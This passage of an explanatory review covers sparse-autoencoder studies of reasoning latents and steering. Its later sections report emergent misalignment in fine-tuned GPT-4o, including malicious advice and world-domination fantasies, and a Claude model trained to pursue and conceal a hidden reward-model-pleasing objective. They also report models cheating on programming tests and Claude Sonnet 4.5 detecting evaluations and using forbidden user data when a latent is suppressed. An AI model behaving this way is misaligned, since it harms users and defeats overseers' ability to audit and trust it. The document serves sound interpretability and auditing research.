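The paper's main example of emerging personas comes from step 120. The judge divides the trace between a diligent calculator and an evaluator who reviews the results, and the text uses "we". However, the trace fails to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It ends by suggesting that this may be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) works. One failed puzzle is weak evidence about average accuracy, but it does show that text can read like a collaboration without the exchange helping.

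A second experiment tested the effect of conversation more directly. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained copies of the model on worked solutions to the same problems in two formats. One set had two to four named characters discussing the problem, and the other had a single voice. A larger Qwen model wrote the 500 training examples in each set, all with correct answers.

At step 40 of reinforcement learning, the model first trained on dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, the one first trained on monologues solved 28 percent, and the one trained on neither solved about 6 percent. Most of the early benefit came from training on worked examples in either format, and the dialogue format added about 10 points. Kim and colleagues write that the dialogue group also finished higher, but with Qwen2.5-3B the two groups eventually converged, as they note in the caption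 to their chart.

Dialogue examples sped up learning in both models, but only Llama 3.2 3B had a large advantage from them late in training. Its accuracy at step 70 was 11 percent after dialogues and 5 percent after monologues. By step 150, it was 40 percent after dialogues and about 18 percent after monologues.

This is stronger evidence than the steering result, because the two sets of examples cover the same problems and give the same answers. But they differ in more than the number of voices. In one dialogue about common factors, the first speaker wrongly rules out the pair 2 and 7, and the second points out the mistake. The monologue on the same problem goes straight to the right answer. The instructions for generating dialogues also included a note that disagreement could help, while those for monologues called only for step-by-step reasoning. The models may have benefited from seeing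 mistakes found and corrected. Testing monologues in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes would separate this explanation from the effect of having several voices.

In another test mentioned in the Google abstract, dialogues that led to wrong answers still sped up learning compared with training on answers alone. This suggests that the models were learning a way of working rather than particular solutions, but it doesn't show that the way of working has to be a conversation.

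Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. They trained models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to judge 23,299 fact-checked political claims. These models improved faster at first than models without the dialogue training. The experiment had no monologue group, so the benefit could have come from practice with worked reasoning in any format.

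### What the study claims about minds

Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. They add that the distinction may be unclear even for humans, since some theories hold that individual thought develops from conversation with others. The personality scores reflect a judge's impression of parts of the text, and the researchers don't claim that the model contains distinct persons.

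It does, however, assume that something social is being simulated. Its abstract attributes better reasoning to "the implicit simulation of complex, multi-agent-like interactions", and both of the options it leaves open involve a simulated discussion. A more modest explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards checking and trying again, and the model expresses these steps in phrases that people use with one another. The behaviour counts, steering results and training curves all fit this explanation, which doesn't require internal perspectives that persist from one passage to the next.

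Researchers looking for such perspectives would have to track them in the activations as the trace unfolds. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) proposes a way to do this without an SAE. The method builds a direction for each of several personas from differences between contrasting activations, then measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction at every step of its reasoning. The paper also sets two tests for a persona account: whether the changing pattern of alignment predicts correct answers, and whether steering along the same directions changes the model's behavior.

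## Whether reasoning features track reasoning or its vocabulary

Kim and colleagues chose their latent because it was active in conversation. Other researchers have looked for latents that represent reasoning, often starting from words that mark hesitation or a change of course in a reasoning model's output, such as "wait", "maybe" and "however". A latent found this way might represent doubt or reflection, or it might only detect those words.

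### Latents near "wait" and "maybe"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for reasoning latents in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained their own SAE, with 65,536 latents, at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered. Half of the training text came from chats and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

To build a list of reasoning words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. They looked for words that were much more common in the traces, dropped those that are very common in books, and chose ten of the rest. They then gave every latent a ReasonScore:

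ReasonScore = (share near reasoning words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A latent's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all the latents' average activations. "Near" covers the two tokens before a reasoning word and the three after it. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the latent responds to only one word and 1 if it responds equally to all ten. A latent that responds equally to two words and to none of the others has an H of 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43 percent of its value. The score therefore favours latents that respond to the whole vocabulary over a detector for "wait" alone.

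Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, or reflection on earlier steps. They steered with each one on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by adding the latent's direction at twice its highest observed activation. Nine latents raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by more than two points. They then tested the nine that raised accuracy, and one that shortened the traces, on two more benchmarks. The results below use a majority vote over four attempts at each problem.

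| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The paper reports gains of 13.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 2.2 points on MATH-500, from different latents. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, has only 30 problems, so the gain there is four more correct answers. The gain on MATH-500 is 11 more correct answers out of 500. The researchers had also used MATH-500 to choose the latents, which tends to inflate the result.

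Six of the seven latents in the published results improved all three scores, including those on the two benchmarks that weren't used for selection. That is some evidence of a real effect, but all six were compared with the same unsteered baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make every latent look better. Latent 61104 gave the best AIME result while making traces slightly shorter, so longer traces don't explain that result.

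Galichin and colleagues also tested when these latents appear. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary text, then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. They counted a latent as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the new SAE. None of the 46 latents were present when the SAE was trained further on the reasoning model with ordinary text, and 4 percent were present with the base model and reasoning traces. With both the reasoning model and reasoning traces, 51 or 60 percent were present, depending on the order of training.

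This is good evidence that training on reasoning changed how the model represents such text, since the base model processed the same traces and produced few of these latents. But a model trained to write "Wait" at the right moments would probably also develop new directions for producing that word.

### Three criteria and a test with inserted words

Many studies look for reasoning features by selecting latents that are much more active on reasoning traces than on other text. Because the two kinds of text also differ in wording and style, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The latent must be active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and respond similarly when someone rewords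 the reasoning without changing its logic.

The researchers selected 100 candidate latents in each of 22 configurations, which combined six language models with different layers, sets of reasoning traces and selection methods. Their main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between a latent's average activation on reasoning traces and on ordinary text from the Pile, divided by the standard deviation. No passage was longer than 64 tokens.

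For the second criterion, they found the tokens that most activated each latent and inserted a few into ordinary passages, typically three tokens in 64. They tried eight methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, and inserting short phrases, and kept whichever had the largest effect. They called a rise in activation large if d was at least 0.8 and small if it was between 0.2 and 0.5.

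In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of candidates showed at least a small rise; across all 22, the range was 43 to 96 percent. Large rises were much less consistent, as these results show for candidates chosen using mathematical traces.

| Model and layer | Large rise | Any rise of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% |
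| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% |

The third row uses the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, but Ma and colleagues chose latents by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so they did not test the 46 latents as a group. Latents chosen for responding near ten particular words would probably be at least as sensitive to inserted words as the ones they tested, but nobody has shown this.

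Inserted words can also raise activation without reproducing the full response to reasoning. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning traces, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap. The average after insertion nearly matched the average on reasoning traces (550 and 558, against 417 on ordinary text), but a few very large activations dominate the averages.

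### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidate latents barely responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to try to disprove the reasoning label for up to 20 of these per configuration. For each latent, Gemini first proposed a pattern it might detect. It then wrote ordinary text containing that pattern and reworded the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most.

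Ordinary text counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning samples. A reworded passage counted against the latent if it produced less than 5 percent of that activation. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the latent. It classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. The other configurations produced none either.

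One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to planning language with words such as "separately" and "individually". It was active on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400 in stages, but also on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts. Another was active on a trace that included a statement that subtraction was needed to work out how many stickers Jane had left, but inactive when Gemini explained the same subtraction without "I" or "Initially". These are convincing counterexamples because the arithmetic stayed the same while the style changed.

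### Why sparsity might favour a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep the vocabulary of reasoning and lose the rest. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs across traces, such as "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over n directions, all at right angles to one another and to the cue.

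They then assume that the SAE has already found all these directions, and look for the code with the lowest squared error plus L1 penalty. Since the directions are perpendicular, the best code treats each coordinate separately, moving every value towards zero by λ/2 and setting any value smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. The cue is a single coordinate, so its strength falls only from a to a − λ/2. But the varied part is spread across n coordinates, each with a typical size of b/√n, so most of them drop below the threshold as n grows.

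The theorem says that the code retains, on average, at most this share of the varied part's squared length:

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives lower values than the bound.

| Varied directions (n) | Typical size of each coordinate | Upper bound on share kept | Exact share kept | Share of the cue kept |
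|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 5% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

A TopK SAE has the same problem, because with a fixed number of active latents, the share it can keep also approaches zero as n grows.

The argument holds only if the varied part is spread thinly over many directions. Suppose instead that reasoning consists of 900 steps, such as checking a sum or abandoning a case, and that each activation contains one of them at full strength. That step would be a single coordinate of size 1, and the code would keep 81 percent of it, the same as the cue. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sparse in this way.

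Mathematically, v₁ could be a direction for a word, but it could equally be a direction for "reconsidering the last step" that all the traces share. In that second case, the SAE would keep exactly what researchers hope to find. Ma and colleagues present this mathematical model as motivation for their experiments, and only the experiments can show which kind of direction an SAE has kept.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

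If "Wait, actually" appears in the middle of a recipe, a human reader will suspect a change of mind. A latent that represents changes of mind should respond too, at least until the next words show that nothing has changed. Under the insertion test, this response would count as evidence that the latent only tracks vocabulary. The test can show that words are enough to activate a latent, but it can't distinguish a latent that detects the words from one that represents what they usually mean.

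Some of Gemini's counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning passage explains how to review a novel, starting with the author's aims and moving on to the themes, which many people would call reasoning. Another passage originally describes someone working out which recent advances in AI to discuss, but what appears to be the reworded version states only that generative AI is advancing fast. The rewording keeps the conclusion but drops the deliberation, so a latent that tracks reasoning should not activate on it.

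The candidates may also be poorly chosen. The Pile contains scientific papers and answers to mathematical questions, so a true reasoning latent would be active on some of the "ordinary" text and rank lower. A 64-token passage holds only a step or two of reasoning, which is too short to reveal a latent that tracks the course of an argument.

The study also lacks a positive control, a correctly labeled latent that passes the tests. Useful latents often have exceptions. The "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied missed "short", and the Arabic latent in the one-layer model missed some prefixes. A determined search for three failures of each kind might reject those latents too. Running the same search on latents for code errors or a particular city would show how far the result of zero out of 248 is specific to reasoning.

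None of this supports the claim that any particular latent represents reflection. That claim implies that the latent tracks a process, whatever words express it, so rewording is a fair way to test it. But the criteria are too strict for testing whether a latent has anything to do with reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results do not rule out latents that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread across many latents.

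### The "Oh!" latent under the same tests

Ma and colleagues did not examine latent 30939, the "Oh!" latent that Kim and colleagues steered, but similar tests could be run on it. Kim and colleagues connect the latent with surprise and changes of perspective, so the tests would need to check whether it tracks those rather than reasoning in general.

The insertion test would add "Oh!" to weather reports and assembly instructions. The latent would probably respond, since it is described as a discourse marker. A better false positive would be "Oh! What a lovely garden", which expresses surprise without any change of view. The rewording test could take a trace in which the model writes "Oh! I can't use 25 twice" and replace this with "The rules allow each number once, so that attempt fails", which keeps the change of course but removes the exclamation. If the latent did not activate on the reworded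 trace, the simplest conclusion would be that it detects the exclamation.

Even then, the rise in accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured on number puzzles would remain valid, because it is an effect of the latent's direction on the model.

### What a latent detects and what its direction does

A latent that detects only the word "wait" can still change how a model reasons. Amplifying it makes the model write "Wait" more often, and a model trained on traces full of self-correction has learned to re-examine the problem after that word. Ma and colleagues describe this mechanism. It would mean that the steering results of Galichin and colleagues are real but don't support their labels for the latents. One could test this by steering while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words. If accuracy still rose, steering would be doing more than making the model write those words.

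For the same reason, Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a test of what a latent represents, but they did run a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B.

| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The phrase "minimal changes" in the abstract doesn't fit a fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The steered model scored well below that, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues used the same relative steering strength as Galichin and colleagues, who had first tried strengths from 1 to 8 to find a safe range for their own model. The damage to Gemma at this one strength is little evidence about whether weaker steering would help.

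The steering strength can even reverse the effect that a label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3 1.7B with a latent they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its nature contained a disclaimer. Moderate amplification reduced this to 34 percent and strong amplification to zero, as the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 at the moderate strength were free of heavy repetition.

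A latent with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as its label suggested, but also made every answer use "we", up from 6 percent. Nearly all the text remained fluent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other clean switch of this kind. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

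Reasoning words can also become more frequent while the reasoning gets worse. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems. In Thinking mode the model writes a trace before its solution, and in NoThinking mode the researchers leave the trace empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode. On easy problems, words such as "therefore" made up 6.1 percent of the tokens that activated the main Thinking latents, compared with 2.9 percent for NoThinking. Mathematical symbols made up a larger share for NoThinking. Since the two modes produce different kinds of text, these differences may reflect the text as much as the model's computation.

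Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the three most active Thinking latents, one at a time. Suppressing latent 28634 added 34 expressions such as "wait" and "let me think" per 1,000 tokens. The output became more than five times as long and highly repetitive, and the model never put its answer in the required box. Suppressing latent 4416, which the researchers describe as a reasoning monitor, removed 19 such expressions per 1,000 tokens, but the output again grew about fivefold and the model boxed only 10 percent of its answers. Counting these expressions alone would suggest more reflection in the first case and less in the second, but both interventions broke the model's output. Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting share the same latents. They report no comparison with other, equally active latents, and removing any of the strongest parts of an activation might do similar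 damage.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) included that kind of control in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, a study of multiple-choice questions with two small Gemma 3 models. Classifiers using SAE latents predicted wrong answers moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.72. They removed latents that depended too much on the prompt's format, the order of the options or the topic, then tested the rest by changing them one at a time. Changing them on the text of the question or the options made 0.19 percent of initially wrong cases right, compared with 0.06 percent for random latents. In total, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right ones became wrong. The direction of the effect was also unstable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The latents that predicted errors therefore influenced answers slightly more than random ones did, but were almost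 no help in correcting those errors.

Changing several latents together may work better than changing one. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran Pythia models on school mathematics problems with and without step-by-step prompting. Copying the values of a small set of latents from the step-by-step run into the direct one made the answer more probable. The experiment needs no labels for the latents, so a wrong label can't undermine it. But the copied values might carry an intermediate result instead of a way of reasoning.

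Reasoning may also be easier to find in whole steps than in single tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE that encodes each step of a trace given the preceding context, so the code concentrates on what the step adds. Linear probes on these codes could predict whether a step was correct and logical. This is compatible with the failure to find any single latent for reasoning, because a probe can combine many latents.

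## Finding the cause of harmful behaviour in GPT-4o and auditing other models

Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and other harms in Claude 3 Sonnet but did not show that using any of them could make a model safer. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to investigate why training GPT-4o to give bad answers on one narrow subject made it malicious on many others, an effect they could already reproduce.

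Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning GPT-4o. They trained the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, some models trained this way fantasized about world domination or chose Hitler as their ideal dinner guest.

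Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. A grader scored each fine-tuned model on 44 unrelated questions, counting answers as misaligned only if they were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the wrong answers caused misalignment, and they did so in every set. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

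Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect. Because a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspected that training was strengthening something the model had already learned. In some reasoning traces, the model mentioned playing a character such as a "bad boy persona", which supported this suspicion.

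### Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning

The researchers trained a TopK SAE on 136 billion tokens of text, using activations from the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. They used the base model because they expected the important features to have formed before the model became a chat assistant. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

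For every latent, they measured how much its average activation on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. They then numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth largest increase.

A latent can become more active without causing the harmful behaviour, so the researchers next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at a range of strengths, using the highest that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. This left ten latents, of which #10 had the strongest effect. None of the nine latents whose activity had increased more than #10's made the final ten.

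To interpret latent #10, Wang and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most. In web data, these were usually quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two German airmen laughing about their attacks on British targets. In chat data, the latent activated on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

To check whether the latent represented harmful requests in general, the researchers used o3-mini to pick out the jailbreaks that tell the model to become a character without scruples. The latent's highest activation on a prompt distinguished these jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Six of the other nine latents had some connection with sarcasm, such as activating on long passages of deliberately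 bad advice.

### Steering up and down

Adding the direction of latent #10 to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that the misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so latent #10 is an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

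Steering with latent #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

A further experiment suggests why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction, without fine-tuning it, and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice can therefore lower the loss by moving the model in this direction. Because the model has learned to associate toxic characters with many kinds of bad behaviour, this also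 makes it behave badly in other ways.

### The latent as a warning sign

The change in latent #10 completely separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in these experiments. Nine of the misaligned models had been used to rank the latents, so the test was easier than it looks. But the change in the latent also distinguished the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which had not been used in the ranking.

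The more useful results come from models that seemed fine on the 44 questions. When only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, the latent was clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

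Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers made some of its output both incoherent and misaligned, while latent #10 activated fairly weakly. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, but a low reading on this latent still doesn't show that a model is safe.

Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent using questions that exposed the bad behaviour. A developer worried about an unknown problem would not have such questions, so the researchers ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data.

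| Latent | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four latents that steered misalignment most strongly were all in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But that person would still have to recognise that a latent for sarcasm mattered, and would need a way to measure the unknown behaviour in the steering test.

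Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who found such a direction without an SAE by taking the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. This direction also caused misalignment in a normal model, and removing it reduced misalignment in several others. The SAE added a set of separate latents that researchers could interpret from web text. Wang and colleagues write that it let them progress faster than simpler methods, but they are describing their experience, not a measured comparison.

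### Reversing the damage

Further training reversed the misalignment with very little data and without an SAE. The model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of about zero after 30 more steps on secure code (120 examples). Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5 percent after 35 steps.

On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems to reduce harmful behaviour in general more than it reduces insecure coding.

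### Follow-up studies

OpenAI later examined the latents whose activity had fallen. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the largest fall was in a latent for clear explanatory writing, which was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening this latent brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1 percent of answers were incoherent. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour when strengthened caused only limited misalignment when weakened in the original model. Training on bad advice therefore seems both to strengthen a harmful character and to weaken the usual helpful one.

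The original method needs two closely related models, one with the bad behaviour and one without, and can miss latents whose activity changes little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both problems by estimating how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how fast the model's loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. If the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit along d, and the activation is 3 units further along d than average, then δ is 0.6, so removing those 3 units should raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. The researchers subtract the same estimate for a harmless answer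 to the same prompt, so that latents common to both answers cancel out.

They applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice. The 100 highest-scoring latents included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 latents whose activation had changed most. They also studied a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a user's beliefs. The same latent had the highest score in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 percent.

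Dupre la Tour and Mossing called this latent "provocative" because it responds to emotionally charged political argument and its direction is close to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Their result complicates the explanation based on characters, because an inflammatory tone may be enough to cause the harmful behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations had found persona and style hard to separate, and includes a test meant to separate them. It also compares its persona direction with matched random directions, and extracts it before any misaligned model exists, which is better evidence that the direction was already there.

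The main findings also hold outside OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception, and weakened ones related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned.

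They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But the model didn't necessarily learn a latent from the documents that activate it. Showing that it did would require training a model without those documents.

### A model with a hidden objective

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their investigation was fairly easy, because they already knew what was wrong and could test for it, and the fine-tuning was brief. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder problem. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams to find its bad behaviour without telling them what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues consider SAEs especially useful for this kind of task, where the concept being sought is unknown.

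The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it acquired this objective. It first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

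According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. In this contest, SAEs therefore helped people find a problem they had not been told about.

Later tests with AI agents as auditors make it less clear how much the SAE contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in one earlier study succeeded when the SAE was trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

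An ordinary text search can do the same job. When agents in the 2026 tests could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

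Anthropic has also used SAE latents to assess a model before releasing it. Developers learn little from a safety test if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and the company wanted to know whether unstated suspicions of this kind affected its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model, compares the model's internal features at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* identifies these features as SAE latents. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" became much more active on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that a latent for "rationalism and AI safety" also grew stronger, and that such latents responded to a set of emails meant to provoke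 blackmail.

The researchers then suppressed these latents and ran automated behavioural tests. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent made unethical behaviour more likely overall. In one scenario, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to use the data, but with the latent suppressed it trained on the data while stating that this broke the rules.

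In another scenario, the model managed a mine that was poisoning nearby villages. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, but with the latent suppressed it continued to put production first.

These two examples support different conclusions. In the mining case, suppression removed a suspicion that the model had stated openly, but in the data case, the model's refusal, as quoted in the system card, cites consent, privacy and the law and doesn't mention a test. Suppressing a latent for suspicious content might also weaken the model's general wariness, which would be useful even outside tests. Anthropic notes that the effect doesn't require deliberate deception, because recognizing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

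Anthropic also checked how well the latents predicted behaviour when nobody was steering the model, using ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance, so they account for a small part of the variation at most. In all the suppression experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

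Anthropic continued this kind of work with later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used SAE latents alongside attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a computation influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

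### Descriptions in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It encodes each activation as a written description instead of a list of latents. One module, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second module, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. Like an SAE, the NLA is trained to reconstruct activations with a small squared error.

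Both modules begin as copies of the language model under study. The researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. At that stage, the NLA explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

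The two modules then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradient descent can't pass the error back through a sequence of chosen words. It gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction, and a penalty for drifting away from normal language. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

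An NLA takes far more compute than an SAE because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### SAEs and NLAs on the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two tools on the model with the hidden objective. They trained an SAE and an NLA at the same layer, on general data without the invented documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew about the biases of reward models as a documented phenomenon.

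| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| First stage only | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | More successes | No reliable improvement |

The SAE revealed latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA sometimes described the same behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". Giving agents the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

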